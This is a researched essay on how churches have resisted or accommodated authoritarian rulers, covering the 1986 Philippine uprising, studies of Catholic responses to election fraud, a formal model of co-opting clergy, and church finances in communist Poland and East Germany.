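Marcos called an early presidential election for February 7, 1986, and Corazon Aquino ran against him. Before the vote, the Catholic bishops warned of a "conspiracy of lies" and called on citizens to monitor the polls, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Philippine Catholic Church issues sharp warning against election fraud*. A volunteer organization, the National Citizens' Movement for Free Elections (NAMFREL), monitored the polls and ran its own count. Church-owned Radio Veritas broadcast election news that the pro-Marcos media would not. Iglesia ni Cristo, an independent Filipino church, however, endorsed Marcos.

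Aquino led comfortably in NAMFREL's tally, but Marcos led in the official count. Thirty-five computer workers walked out of the official counting center, protesting that the government was tampering with the results, and took refuge in Baclaran Church. The CIA judged in *Philippine Election Irregularities* that the ruling party had reversed an Aquino victory, most dramatically by disenfranchising her likely supporters in the cities. West (1986) wrote in *Mr Marcos Rigs the Poll* that the Church had taken over the leadership of the opposition.

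### "No moral basis"

The country's 104 bishops spent two days on their response and rewrote it three times, according to Time. By tradition at Dionisio's institute, Bishop Francisco Claver, a Jesuit, wrote the first draft there. Dionisio heard the bishops' response on February 14 at a wake Mass on a university football field for Evelio Javier, an opposition politician whom gunmen had killed three days earlier.

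The bishops said that the polls were "unparalleled in the fraudulence of their conduct" and that a government that takes or keeps power by fraud "has no moral basis". If rulers would not correct the wrong themselves, the bishops said, the people had a serious moral duty to make them correct it, without violence. They asked each community of believers to judge the election for itself and, if it agreed with them, to decide together how to act.

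Marcos had called the election to show he had a mandate, and on February 15 parliament proclaimed him the winner. The bishops had no power over the count, but they could tell Catholics, who made up about 80% of 54 million Filipinos, that they had no moral duty to obey this government. This helped with the coordination problem that Chilton and Versteeg describe, because a Catholic who heard the statement at Mass knew that everyone else in the building had heard it too. (Applying their argument to the Philippines is an inference.) A newspaper editorial of the time in Papers Past credited the bishops with a "tremendous impact" and with helping to bring people into the streets.

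The statement also had influence abroad. New Zealand's prime minister, David Lange, cited it when he declined to send Marcos a telegram, according to Papers Past. On February 15, President Ronald Reagan said that the fraud and violence had been "largely" the ruling party's work, according to a US State Department (1986) letter. The Vatican, however, criticized the bishops. On February 16, Aquino launched a campaign of civil disobedience before a crowd that some estimated at two million, and asked Filipinos to boycott companies owned by Marcos's friends.

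### Saturday, February 22: a failed coup and a radio appeal

The bishops had no part in the plot that set off what happened next. Juan Ponce Enrile, the defense minister, and a group of officers called the Reform the Armed Forces Movement planned to storm the palace at 2 a.m. on Sunday and install a junta led by Enrile. The fullest account is on StuartXchange, a website with an hour-by-hour chronology drawn from newspapers, books and interviews. One of the plotters' agents in the palace had confessed, and Ver was mining the riverbank where they planned to land. The plotters were recruiting inside the palace in January, before the vote, so the stolen election cannot have been their original motive.

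By early Saturday afternoon, Enrile knew that the plot had failed. He decided to make a stand at Camp Aguinaldo, the defense headquarters on the Manila highway EDSA, and to present himself as a victim of arrest orders rather than a coup plotter. He called the American and Japanese ambassadors and Cardinal Sin. "I will be dead within one hour," he told Sin. General Fidel Ramos, the deputy chief of the armed forces, joined him at six o'clock. At 6:45 the two men, who had about 320 soldiers, told reporters that they no longer recognized Marcos as commander in chief, and Enrile admitted to cheating by 350,000 votes in his own region.

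Enrile's side had specifically asked for Radio Veritas, which was the only station to carry the story until about 10:30 that night. In a speech published by the Philippine Senate, Enrile recalled that a priest from the station phoned him soon after three.

Cardinal Sin hesitated at first. One listener recalled that the first time he went on the air, he told people not to be alarmed and to stay home. A group of Aquino supporters was meeting in a suburb with Bishop Teodoro Bacani and the local heads of NAMFREL. They wanted crowds, so Bacani and one of the NAMFREL organizers ran to a phone booth to call Sin. At around nine, Sin spoke again and asked people to support "our two good friends".

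In the recording that Rappler transcribed, Cardinal Sin said he would be very happy if people could be around at Camp Aguinaldo to show their solidarity. The Inquirer's *#INQStory Cardinal Sin calls on Filipinos to support Ramos and Enrile* prints another address from that night, timed at 11 p.m., in which he asked people to pray, stay calm and be ready, and said those who wished to bring food should do so. He also told the enclosed orders of nuns to begin fasting. A journalist later quoted him as telling listeners to leave their homes at once, which is stronger than the wording that survives.

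The other important appeal came from Agapito "Butz" Aquino, the murdered man's brother. His protest movement had voted to wait for instructions, but he went to the camp anyway. He found a Radio Veritas reporter on the phone there and, at about 10:20 p.m., asked listeners to meet him outside a department store in nearby Cubao. Four people came at first, but by midnight there were close to 10,000, and they marched to the camp.

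Marcos could probably have ended the revolt that night, when the rebels had a few hundred soldiers inside the camp and not many more civilians at the gates. He repeatedly telephoned the police commander for Manila, General Prospero Olivas, and told him to disperse the crowd. Olivas said "Yes, sir" each time and did nothing, because he had already promised Ramos his support. Ver ordered the head of military intelligence to destroy Radio Veritas, but that officer was preparing to change sides and only sent men to look at the building. When Ver tried to cut off the camps' electricity, a retired general at the power company objected that a blackout would also hit the hospital where Marcos's mother was a patient.

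### Sunday, February 23: the tanks on Ortigas Avenue

Most of the crowd had gone home before dawn, and Butz Aquino thought he had about 2,000 people left. At 5:30 a.m. some forty armed men wrecked Radio Veritas's main transmitters north of Manila with axes and rifles. The station continued on an emergency transmitter that reached only the main island, Luzon. At eight o'clock Sin ordered James Reuter, an American Jesuit, to find another transmitter. Reuter was already relaying messages for the revolt, using radio links to Ramos and the station and a telephone line to the US embassy.

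People came back to EDSA after breakfast, and by lunchtime several hundred thousand were there. In the early afternoon Enrile crossed the highway to join Ramos in Camp Crame, with nuns saying the rosary beside his soldiers. At about the same time, General Artemio Tadiar led a column of marines with tanks and armored carriers up EDSA toward them. Civilians who had overtaken the column stopped buses at the corner of Ortigas Avenue, about two kilometers from the camps, and the passengers got out and formed a barricade.

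According to a teacher whose letter is in StuartXchange, a priest asked the women to stand in front, reasoning that soldiers would find it harder to shoot them. GMA News and VERA Files both describe nuns kneeling with rosaries before the armored vehicles. The marines tried to go around the crowd by breaking through a wall into a vacant lot, but people blocked the far side too. Tadiar radioed the army commander, General Josephus Ramas, who told him to ram through regardless of casualties.

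Tadiar did not do it. Two women had got hold of him by then, and one reminded him that they used to be neighbors. His uncle, a judge, appealed to him by name over Radio Veritas. At around four he climbed on a tank and asked the crowd to let him pass, but they refused. The crews started the engines, and one tank rolled forward about a meter. Butz Aquino was sitting in front of it with a nun on either side, and he waited for the nuns to move. "They didn't budge," he said, so he stayed too. Soon afterward Ramas sent the tanks back to base and told two battalions to find another way into Camp Aguinaldo. Colonel Braulio Balbas, who commanded the battalions, reported at eight that evening that people filled every approach.

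The crowd was less uniformly peaceful than it looks in photographs. One participant said that many civilians had guns in their cars and would have fired back if the soldiers had shot at them. The clergy's constant preaching against taunts and violence therefore seems more important, because one nervous man with a pistol could have given the marines a reason to open fire.

Radio Veritas went silent at 6:30 p.m. when its emergency transmitter failed. It was replaced by DZRJ, a private station controlled by one of Enrile's colonels, who moved its frequency closer to Radio Veritas's. Just after midnight, the Veritas broadcaster June Keithley went on the air and played a campaign song so that listeners would know who it was. People called the station Radyo Bandido, or outlaw radio. Two brothers, aged 13 and 15, operated the radio link to Reuter and Ramos. When their mother wanted them back, Reuter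 told her to give them a chance to be heroes. Nuns prayed on the stairs up to the studio, which was so close to the palace that Ver's men never thought to look there.

### Monday and Tuesday: the army comes apart

At dawn on Monday, the human barricade behind Camp Aguinaldo failed when riot troops used tear gas and truncheons on the crowd. Balbas's marines broke through the east wall and set up howitzers, mortars and machine guns about 200 meters from Ramos's headquarters.

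Defections (refusals by soldiers and officials to carry out the ruler's orders) saved the rebels. At 6:20 a.m. the helicopters that Marcos's side expected to attack Camp Crame landed there instead, and their commander, Colonel Antonio Sotelo, announced that the whole 15th Strike Wing had changed sides. He had agreed to this on Saturday night. Two jet pilots with orders to bomb the camp flew away. At nine o'clock Ramas ordered Balbas to fire. Balbas answered that he was still positioning the cannons and looking for maps, and he said much the same twenty minutes later. Meanwhile, on live television, Ver asked Marcos for permission to attack, and Marcos refused. Balbas withdrew at about half past twelve.

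At 6:27 Keithley announced that Marcos had fled the country. Ramos had told her the report was confirmed, but it was false. People poured onto EDSA to celebrate. The crowd was still there, and had grown far larger, when Marcos appeared on television to prove that he had not left. In an interview in StuartXchange, Keithley said people still tell her that it was all propaganda and that the rebels used her. Ramos called it a comedy of errors.

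American pressure was also growing. On Saturday, the White House had publicized the rebels' charges of fraud (Reagan Library, 1986). On Monday, it threatened to end military aid if Marcos used force, and privately offered him asylum. Early on Tuesday, Marcos asked Senator Paul Laxalt, a friend of Reagan's, whether he should resign. "I think you should cut, and cut cleanly," Laxalt said, according to the Inquirer's *Timeline* (2014). That same night, American officials wanted Sin to intercede with Aquino over the terms of Marcos's exit, according to StuartXchange. A senior judge swore Aquino in as president on Tuesday morning. Marcos held his own inauguration at noon, and at about nine that evening American helicopters took him from Manila on his way to Hawaii.

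### What the Church supplied

Radio Veritas was the Church contribution that would have been hardest to replace. Ramos said he had only a very limited telephone system for reaching his commanders, and that the station even relayed tactical messages to them. Sin told Independent Catholic News that the transmitters had been a gift from the Knights of Columbus, an American Catholic organization. After the station went off the air, the people who had run it were the important contribution. A rebel colonel provided the new studio, but the broadcaster whose voice listeners recognized and the network that fed her news came from the Church's station.

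It is harder to say how much Sin's appeal mattered, because he and Butz Aquino spoke within about two hours of each other on the same station, and some Aquino supporters were already on their way. Rose Marie Arenas, who organized food for the rebels, was sure that only the cardinal could have brought out the priests and nuns. That seems right, and their presence mattered because clergy held the gates through the nights, when other people went home. On Sunday night, the singer Freddie Aguilar found only a few nuns and seminarians, a priest, some soldiers and about 25 sleepy civilians at one gate. Most of the crowd probably needed less persuading than the clergy did.

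Sin could not split the army. Olivas and Sotelo had both chosen the rebels by Saturday night, before the crowd was large, and the officers' movement had spent months cultivating men like them. Some of the claimed defections may have been a bluff. Ramos claimed the support of 90% of the provincial field commanders, according to Papers Past's *Filipinos’ revolt leaders claim backing of army*, but he had also told Butz Aquino that he had 3,000 people in the camp when he had about 300 soldiers. The crowd mainly affected officers who had not yet chosen a side. It forced Tadiar to choose between disobeying orders and killing nuns, and it gave the rebels time to telephone other officers.

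### Objections to a church-centered account

The Philippine bishops recalled "the spirit of that miracle" in a letter for the uprising's fortieth anniversary (Digal, 2026). Some Catholics call the uprising the Rosary Revolution, though others find this too flattering to the Church.

Historians have good reason to give more space to the palace and to Washington than to the church. In the excerpts from Stanley Karnow's *In Our Image* (1989) in the StuartXchange chronology, much of the drama comes from American officials trying to persuade Reagan to abandon a friend. Colonel Arturo Aruiza, one of Marcos's aides, blamed paralysis in the palace. The generals were waiting for orders, but Marcos was ill, and his doctors and guards would not let anyone wake him. A healthier or more ruthless ruler might have sent the marines in on Saturday night, before the cardinal or anyone else had put enough people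 on the road to stop them.

A common objection on the Philippine left is that this account starts too late and focuses on the wrong people. Peasants, workers and students had resisted Marcos since the early 1970s, often at the cost of their lives, while the bishops were still practicing "critical collaboration" with his government. The Communist Party and its allies had urged a boycott of the February election, which left them with a marginal role in the uprising that followed. One newspaper described the first night's crowd as matrons, professionals and businessmen whose Mercedeses lined the highway, although other witnesses saw street vendors and people from the slums of Tondo, particularly from Sunday on. The left had also been preparing a strike. On Saturday night the large labor federations called a national one for Wednesday in support of Aquino and expected 1.2 million workers to join,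 but Marcos had gone by then.

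## Why many churches do not resist

Histories of 1986 and 1989 feature churches that opposed rulers who then fell, so they are a poor guide to what churches usually do. Dina Lotfy, a political scientist at Cairo University, studied how national Catholic churches responded in 59 cases since the 1990s in which a government in Latin America, Africa, Asia or Eastern Europe allegedly manipulated an election. *Catholic churches’ stances toward electoral manipulation in the post-Third Wave period* (2025) reports that the churches resisted in 32% of cases, called for peace in 34% and took no stance in 34%. Lotfy's examples in *Do Catholic Churches Defend Democracy?* include Venezuela in 2018 for resistance, Sierra Leone in 2023 for calls for peace, and Rwanda for silence.

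Lotfy coded each church's official stance, using a method she describes in an earlier study of 52 religious institutions, most of them Catholic or Islamic. For that study, *Religious Institutions’ Stances towards Autocratization in the Post-Third Wave Period* (Lotfy 2023), she gathered public statements and media reports. Where a cleric disagreed with the institution, she coded the institution's stance. For example, when a Bolivian cardinal endorsed the re-election of President Evo Morales, the bishops' conference said this was his personal opinion, and she recorded the conference's opposition.

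This method leaves out much of what churches did in Poland and East Germany, because actions such as a rector letting hunger strikers sleep in his sacristy involve no official statement. Lotfy also counts calls for peace as appeasement, which is sometimes unfair. The appeal for calm that pastors read out in Leipzig in October 1989 probably helped the protesters.

The type of abuse seems to matter a great deal. The earlier study looked at military coups and at presidents who tried to change or remove their term limits. Of the 20 Catholic churches that faced a term-limit change, 19 (95%) opposed it. The exception was Rwanda's, which had lost its moral authority because some of its clergy took part in the 1994 genocide. One possible reason for the contrast is that a term limit is a written rule, so everyone can see when a president breaks it, whereas people can argue about fraud for months.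 But 95% is also probably too high, because silent churches leave less evidence of their stance. Just over 70 presidents tried to get around term limits in the period, and Lotfy found credible information on the main religious institution's stance in 38 of these attempts.

### Churches as firms

Lotfy's explanation comes from the economics of religion, which treats churches as firms competing for members. A church with a state-protected monopoly can keep its members whatever it says about the government, but it could lose its privileges by opposing the government. A church with rivals risks losing poor members if it sides with the people who oppress them.

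In the 59 cases, churches were more likely to resist when the government did little to favor Catholicism, even if most of the population was Catholic. They were also more likely to resist if they had supported democracy during the "third wave" of democratic transitions, which began in Portugal in 1974. This record mattered most where the church faced strong competition. Lotfy takes this to mean that a church with rivals has to stay consistent with its reputation.

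The statistics are suggestive at best. In the earlier study, institutions with a pro-democratic record had about seven times the odds of opposing the ruler, but the confidence interval ran from about 2 to 37. Religious monopoly was associated with less opposition, but the association was no longer statistically significant once Lotfy controlled for the type of religion. Government favoritism had no clear effect in that study. Cause could also run the other way, since a government may withdraw favors from a church that has criticized it.

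Kate Baldwin, a political scientist at Yale, also starts from self-interest but emphasizes schools. In *Church and Liberal Democratic Institutions in Africa* (2025), she uses evidence from 34 African countries to argue that a ruler can take over a church's schools far more easily than its worship. Churches with many schools therefore want courts and parliaments that can restrain the ruler, particularly if parents pay part of the schools' cost. One of her main examples is Zambia, where Catholic bishops joined Protestant churches and lawyers' associations in 2001 to oppose a third term for President Frederick Chiluba. The magazine *America* (2026) credits them with a decisive part in his departure.

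### Chile and Argentina

The best-known version of the competition argument is about Latin America's military dictatorships. In *Rendering unto Caesar*, Gill (1997) compared twelve countries and concluded that Catholic bishops turned against dictators where Protestants and spiritist groups were winning over poor Catholics, and stayed on good terms with the generals where they had little competition. His main contrast is between Chile and Argentina.

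General Augusto Pinochet seized power in Chile in September 1973. The Catholic Church at first hoped that the army would restore order and step aside. As the arrests and killings continued, Cardinal Raúl Silva Henríquez of Santiago backed an ecumenical Committee for Peace, which helped victims' families. It closed under government pressure in 1975, and the cardinal replaced it with the Vicariate of Solidarity, which was harder to shut down because it was part of his archdiocese. The Vicariate assisted relatives of the disappeared and sent evidence of abuses to the press and international organizations. A Chilean commission later counted 3,065 people killed or disappeared. *Old Allies, New Opponents* attributes the bishops' growing unity after 1975 partly to self-defense, because the regime had attacked individual bishops and the Christian Democratic Party. Foreign donations and the loyalty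 of poor Catholics also grew in this period.

The Argentine armed forces took power in 1976 and killed as many as 30,000 people. The Argentine Church largely welcomed the coup. Medilien and Steigenga write in *Understanding the Catholic Church's Behavior Under the Dictatorships* (2025) that the Church raised human rights cases only in private, cooperated with the military during interrogations, disciplined dissenting priests, and ignored the deaths of clergy and lay people whom the army called subversives.

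The political scientist Samuel Huntington thought that relations between the Catholic Church and authoritarian governments tended to pass through three phases: acceptance, ambivalence and opposition. Chile and the Philippines under Marcos fit this pattern well. The Argentine bishops never got much beyond acceptance during the seven-year dictatorship, so the phases are better read as describing churches that eventually resisted.

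Gill attributes the difference to religious competition, according to The Christian Century's *Rendering Unto Caesar, by Anthony Gill, and Religious Politics in Latin America*. By the 1940s, Chile's bishops were competing with Protestants for followers among the poor. This brought the bishops into closer contact with poor people and made them readier to defend them after the 1973 coup. Argentina's bishops had few competitors and continued to neglect the poor.

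Medilien and Steigenga think the timing is wrong for Protestant competition to explain why Chile's Catholic Church moved closer to the poor. Between 1930 and 1960, Chile's Protestants grew from 63,400 to 418,380, while the Catholic Church grew from 4.2 million members to 7.19 million. It is unclear whether so small a rival would have alarmed the bishops. Some of the work that brought the Church closer to the poor also began earlier, in response to a shortage of priests. In some districts of over a thousand square kilometers, one priest served 10,000 people. In 1921 a bishop founded an association of young women who organized worship in towns without a parish.

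A church facing competition may ask the state for help rather than move closer to the poor, as Argentina's bishops did in response to the Protestants. Juan Perón's government took Protestant programs off the radio after the Catholic archbishop complained. Gill acknowledges, in the Berkley Center's *Religious Liberty Benefits All Faiths in Latin America*, that Catholics first responded to Protestant growth by trying to restrict it. Rival churches can also give a ruler another source of religious support, as pro-government evangelical leaders have done in Nicaragua.

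Medilien and Steigenga put more weight on each church's history. Chile separated church and state in 1925, which left the bishops with fewer privileges to protect and more freedom from officials. In Argentina, the Church had legitimized military governments since the 1930s and had no strong allies among the political parties. The bishops' beliefs differed too. Ruderer (2024), in *Legitimación religiosa de la violencia*, finds that Catholics in both countries defended some kinds of violence with medieval ideas of just war, but that the language was far more virulent in Argentina.

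History explains the difference more convincingly than competition alone, though it leaves partly open why, a few decades earlier, one church had become close to the army and the other had not. The reviewer in The Christian Century doubted that any single factor could explain the difference, and noted that Gill's method had forced him to put mixed cases into fixed categories. Gill classed El Salvador's bishops as opponents of the regime and Guatemala's as neutral at best, but the reviewer had seen more effective opposition from the Guatemalans.

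### The price of a cleric

Argentina's bishops needed little persuading, but many rulers have had to co-opt religious institutions, winning their support or silence with money, privileges or posts. Under the Ottoman sultans, for example, religious offices came with lucrative duties and tax-exempt incomes, and leading families competed for them. The economists Auriol and Platteau base a model of how rulers co-opt clerics on this history in *Religious Co-option in Autocracy* (2016), and develop a simpler version in *The Explosive Combination of Religious Decentralisation and Autocracy* (2017).

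The ruler wants to stay in power and get rich. Part of the wealth comes from theft and part from secular reforms, such as replacing religious courts. Clerics dislike both the theft and the reforms, but they also want money. Some clerics are moderates, who mind the ruler's policies only a little, and the rest are radicals, who mind them a lot.

The ruler announces the policies and offers a payment, *w*, to every cleric who supports the regime. A cleric who accepts gets *pw* − *θV*, where *p* is the probability that the ruler survives, *V* is how offensive the policies are, and *θ* is how much this cleric minds them. A cleric who refuses gets nothing. The ruler's chance of survival equals the share of the clergy that accepts.

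A cleric who supports the ruler suffers in conscience and reputation whatever happens, but is paid only if the ruler survives, which depends on what other clerics do. A cleric who thinks the others are as likely to refuse as to accept will want twice the payment they would need if they were sure of the others' support. This uncertainty makes a clergy without a leader expensive to buy.

Suppose that 60% of clerics are moderates with a *θ* of 1, the rest are radicals with a *θ* of 3, *V* is 1, and the size of the whole clergy is 1. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Auriol and Platteau.) Buying only the moderates costs the ruler 2 in total and gives a 60% chance of survival. Buying everyone guarantees survival but costs 6, because the ruler makes all clerics the same offer and it has to satisfy the radicals. Buying everyone is better only if holding power is worth more than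 12 to the ruler. Below that, the ruler does better to pay only the moderates and risk a revolt.

The leader of a centralized church negotiates for all its clerics and can divide the money among them. The deal has to compensate the clergy only for their average objection, 1.8 in this example, and no cleric has to guess what the others will do. The leader will try to get more than the minimum, but the ruler has to satisfy one person instead of thousands.

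The model therefore predicts that autocracies are less stable where the clergy is decentralized, as in most of Sunni Islam. When a ruler buys the support of the whole clergy, a centralized clergy will tolerate more reform and corruption than a decentralized one. If all clerics become stricter, the ruler steals less and reforms less to keep their support. If only the radicals become stricter, their support may become too expensive, and the ruler may give up on it and steal more.

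Auriol and Platteau use historical cases to illustrate the model and do not claim to have tested it rigorously. In 1962, for example, Al-Azhar in Cairo issued a religious ruling that forbade peace with Israel. In May 1979, when President Anwar Sadat needed support for his peace treaty, its sheikh issued a ruling that approved the treaty. Clerics who cannot be bought are not necessarily democrats, since a radical in the model may be someone who objects to a more liberal divorce law.

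The Catholic Church does not fit this theory well. It is the most centralized of the large religions and so should be among the easiest to buy, yet it produced the resistance in Poland, Chile and the Philippines. One answer is that the model assumes a church leader within the ruler's reach. Auriol and Platteau say a ruler's ideal arrangement is a unified church whose head is close to political power, which Henry VIII created in England by breaking with Rome. The model fits national churches with no superior abroad much better than it fits a church whose head lives in the Vatican.

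### Congo and Poland

The Catholic Church in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is one of the most persistent resisters in Lotfy's data, with cases in 2011, 2018 and 2023. Before the 2018 election, its bishops mediated between President Joseph Kabila and the opposition. They then sent tens of thousands of observers to polling stations and announced that the official result did not match what the observers had recorded. The declared winner took office anyway. Lotfy attributes this record to the Church's history of supporting democracy and to competition from other churches, which gives it a reason to protect its reputation.

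Poland's Church had an even more famous record of resistance, but it behaved differently after the nationalist Law and Justice party won power in 2015 and began to weaken the courts. Lotfy writes that Catholic support for the government led people to question the Church's moral authority. She thinks the Church no longer had a competitor, since communism was gone and no other faith was nearly as large.

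In *Weapons of the Meek* (2016), the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse argues that churches get the most from governments through "institutional access", which includes seats on joint commissions, a chance to vet laws and officials, and sometimes control of schools or hospitals. Politicians grant this access when they feel threatened and need a trusted church to calm the country. Poland's communist parliament seems to have done this in May 1989, when it passed laws on church property and broadcasting.

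Her data show why churches prefer to do this quietly. She rated church influence on policy in areas such as abortion and education from 0 to 10 in 29 mainly Christian democracies, and gave Poland a 7. About 75% of Poles said that being Catholic was important to being Polish, but 81% did not want religious organizations to influence politics. An open alliance with a party is riskier, both because the party may lose or break its promises and because the church begins to look like one more interest group. *Weapons of the Meek* came out just as Law and Justice was taking power, and the Polish Church's loss of standing since then is what its argument would predict.

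Poland after 2015 was not a dictatorship, and Law and Justice lost power in an election in 2023. Congo's bishops faced a far more dangerous government than Poland's. Still, the Polish Church resisted the government less after 1989 than it had under communism, although it was more independent, and it had less reason to resist.

### Autonomy without resistance

Egypt's Coptic Church bargained over its autonomy with President Hosni Mubarak's government. The Church refused to let the state inspect its budget, and in 2010 its leader, Pope Shenouda III, refused to apply a court ruling on remarriage. The government let both refusals stand and treated Shenouda as the only representative of Egypt's Copts. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reports that the Church delivered Coptic support for Mubarak in return.

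Clergy can also stay silent for reasons that have little to do with a bargain. LSE's *For God and My Country* (2016) describes clergy in Uganda who hardly ever criticized the government. Some thought they would lose followers if they seemed partisan, and some believed they could achieve more by lobbying in private. Others were grateful to the ruling party for bringing peace and allowing freedom of worship. Clergy could also gain money by staying silent, but a ruler would not have needed to pay all of them.

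Autonomy makes resistance possible but does not cause it. A church that depends on the ruler for its leaders and income can hardly resist, but even an independent church must decide that resisting is right, or at least worth the risk. The pressures that Lotfy, Gill and Baldwin describe help explain that decision, but so do the convictions of whoever is in charge, and Santiago might not have had a Vicariate under a different archbishop.

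### Could a richer ruler buy more silence?

Advanced AI could make some rulers much richer, particularly if the state owned the machines or taxed the companies that did. Auriol and Platteau do not discuss AI, but their model gives a rough idea of what might follow. In the example above, a ruler for whom power was worth 10 would buy only the moderates. If AI raised the value of power to 20 and nothing else changed, the ruler would buy the whole clergy. A richer ruler could also more easily afford to put clergy on state salaries and pay for new buildings and church schools.

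But the new wealth might come from policies that clerics hate, such as replacing most workers with machines and keeping the profits. If these policies were three times as offensive as the old ones, buying off all the clerics would cost 18, and the ruler would go back to paying only the moderates. Auriol and Platteau similarly found that when reforms become more profitable, a ruler may push ahead with them and accept more instability. How much silence AI wealth could buy therefore depends partly on how the ruler gets it and who loses by it.

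Some clerics would refuse anything a ruler could sensibly offer, and winning over the others may not help the ruler much. A ruler wants a bishop's blessing because believers trust the bishop, and they may stop doing so once they see what the church got in return. This matters less if the ruler only wants the bishops to keep quiet. It would matter even less if the ruler had machines to do the policing and no longer worried much about unrest the bishops might start, but then the ruler might also have little reason to reward the clergy for their silence.

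## Money the ruler does not control

A ruler who pays a church can also stop paying it. In Auriol and Platteau's model, a cleric who turns down the ruler's offer forgoes only the payment offered. But many clerics already live on money that the ruler could take away. In the earlier example, a moderate cleric who is sure of the other clerics' support wants a payment of 1 to back the regime. If the state already pays that cleric a salary of 1 and would stop it after a refusal, the ruler doesn't need to offer anything more. This extension is not in Auriol and Platteau. If parishioners pay the salary instead, the ruler still has to pay the cleric 1.

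Religious institutions get their income in four main forms, and most combine several of them:

- Small gifts from members, such as collections at services and fees for weddings. To stop these, a ruler has to block or frighten thousands of people.
- Endowments and property, meaning land, buildings or investments that bring in an income. They don't depend on anyone's continued generosity, but a ruler can confiscate them with one law.
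- Transfers from abroad. The donors are out of the ruler's reach, but the money still has to get into the country.
- State salaries and subsidies, which the ruler can stop at any time.

### Poland after the land seizure

Poland's communists at first exempted the Church's estates from the land reform of January 1946 and set aside large sums to rebuild bombed churches. Valkenier (1956), in *The Catholic Church in Communist Poland, 1945-1955*, counts the exemption among the gestures meant to win the clergy's cooperation while the government was still weak. The gestures failed, and before the election of January 1947 the primate told Catholics to vote only for candidates who did not oppose Catholic teaching.

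By 1949 the communists had eliminated most of their other opponents, and that July they opened formal negotiations with the bishops. During the talks, the government nationalized the Church's hospitals and took over its welfare organization, Caritas, accusing the bishops of mismanaging large sums. On March 20, 1950, it confiscated about 375,000 acres of church land, leaving parish priests only the small plots they farmed. Less than four weeks later, the bishops signed an agreement in which they promised, among other things, to teach respect for the state and not to oppose collective farming. The seizure probably added to the pressure on them, but it followed months of press attacks and attempts to turn priests against bishops, so its own effect is hard to judge.

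The law that took the land also created a Church Fund, which was supposed to spend the income from the estates on religious and charitable purposes. Because the state ran the fund, officials could favor cooperative priests. Most parishes came to depend on donations from their own parishioners.

This income was much harder to attack than the land had been. About 95% of the population was at least nominally Catholic after the postwar border changes, and people gave small amounts of cash in thousands of places. The government could not have stopped the collections without confronting a large part of the country.

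Poland's communist government silenced the Catholic bishops even though parishioners kept giving to the Church. In December 1952 police arrested five senior church officials in Kraków on charges that included possessing foreign currency. In September 1953 the government removed Cardinal Wyszyński from office and confined him to a monastery. The remaining bishops promised to follow the government's interpretation of the 1950 agreement, and in December they took a loyalty oath. Donations kept open the parishes that sheltered hunger strikers in 1977 and prisoners' families in 1982, but they could not protect a bishop from arrest.

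### East Germany: coal for church salaries

The Protestant churches in East Germany began with much less financial independence. The state paid them subsidies under obligations dating from the nineteenth century, and its officials enforced payment of the church tax. Ramet describes how the government used this dependence. In 1952 it cut its payments to the church in Brandenburg by 20%, and in early 1953 it stopped all subsidies for a time. It also made other money hard to raise by requiring a permit for every street collection and banning house-to-house collections. In 1956 the justice minister made the church tax voluntary.

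By the end of that year, the eastern churches were close to financial ruin, according to *Den Gegner irgendwo festhalten* (1993), a study based on church and Communist Party archives. It puts the cut in state subsidies at 50%. *Gezahlte Staatsleistungen an die Kirchen in der DDR* (Haupt, 2021) gives yearly figures from the federal archives that don't support so large a cut. They range from 12.0 million marks, in 1956 and after, to 20.2 million in 1981. Even a fall from the highest figure to the lowest would be only about 40%. The loss of enforced church tax may therefore have hurt the churches more than the subsidy cuts did.

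Poland had stopped delivering coal to East Germany, and the country's railways and electricity network were near collapse. So from 1957 the government allowed the West German Protestants to rescue their eastern counterparts through an arrangement that became known as Church Deal A. The western church supplied coal, steel, copper and food worth DM 40 million (West German marks) a year. The East German state kept the goods and paid the eastern churches the equivalent in its own currency. *Sicherung der Importe und der Versorgung der Volkswirtschaft mit Kohle und Koks*, a trade ministry file in the Bundesarchiv, lists coal deals through the Protestant church in 1957 and 1958.

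The government thus got scarce Western goods for money it could print. Official trade between the two Germanys counted one East mark as equal to one West mark. Gey points out in *Die Wirtschaftsbeziehungen zwischen der Bundesrepublik Deutschland und der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik 1949-1989* that this rate had nothing to do with what either mark would buy. If Church Deal A used the same rate, the churches received 40 million East marks a year, more than two and a half times the average state subsidy in Haupt's figures.

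From the early 1960s the West German government bought the freedom of East German political prisoners, partly by delivering goods, in a trade that became Church Deal B. The price per prisoner was DM 40,000 at first and about DM 96,000 from 1977, and 31,755 prisoners had been freed by 1989. The ransoms came from the West German federal budget, so they were not church income. In 1972 the western church added a "Special Programme" and a "Foreign Currency Programme" for the eastern churches. *KoKo* (Judt 2013) includes the church deals in the business of KoKo, the East German state's hard-currency trading organization. KoKo's head had just returned from a business trip to the Protestant welfare organization in Stuttgart on the night he fled to West Berlin in December 1989.

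The total is uncertain. If the DM 40 million arrived every year from 1957 to 1989, Church Deal A alone came to about DM 1.3 billion. *Den Gegner irgendwo festhalten* also gives about DM 100 million from 1972, but it is unclear whether this is a yearly amount or a total. By comparison, Haupt puts all East German state payments to the churches at about 630 million East marks over 41 years.

The eastern churches might not have survived without Western help, according to *Den Gegner irgendwo festhalten*. Ramet reports that in the late 1980s, after decades of losing members, they were still fairly comfortable and ran 44 hospitals. Western money therefore probably helped pay for the rooms where the peace groups met. The government also benefited from Western money, and since 1989 people have asked whether the church's aid helped keep it in power. Gey estimates that East Germany gained more than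 DM 4 billion a year from all West German sources in the 1980s, so the church's share was small. He also quotes the West German politician Egon Bahr, who said that no chancellor in Bonn could have stabilized East Germany's leaders more than twenty Soviet divisions did. This answers the question well for the 1980s but less well for 1957, when the coal arrived during a fuel crisis.

The deals gave the churches an unusual kind of independence, because the state handled every payment and could have ended the arrangement at any time, but would have lost the coal and copper. The state also required strict secrecy, so church leaders could not tell their members how much of the budget came from a bargain with the government. After reunification, costs rose sharply and the churches discovered how much they had relied on the West. Christianity Today's *German Reunification* (1994) reported that they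 were merging congregations and that, for the first time, large rural districts had no Protestant pastor.

### From endowments to state salaries

For centuries many Islamic schools, mosques and charities lived on waqfs, endowments whose income permanently supports a religious or charitable purpose. Becker and Pfaff (2022), in *Church and State in Historical Political Economy*, survey research suggesting that in the late medieval and early modern Middle East these endowments gave clerics an advantage over rulers, who needed legitimacy from Islamic schools and courts more than the clerics needed the state.

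Wealth on this scale also tempts rulers to seize it. Many European princes took church property during the Reformation and used it to reward loyal supporters or pay for secular projects. Becker and Pfaff argue that a ruler is more likely to turn on an established church if the church owns assets the ruler wants, or if a cheaper ideology, such as nationalism, can justify the ruler's power just as well.

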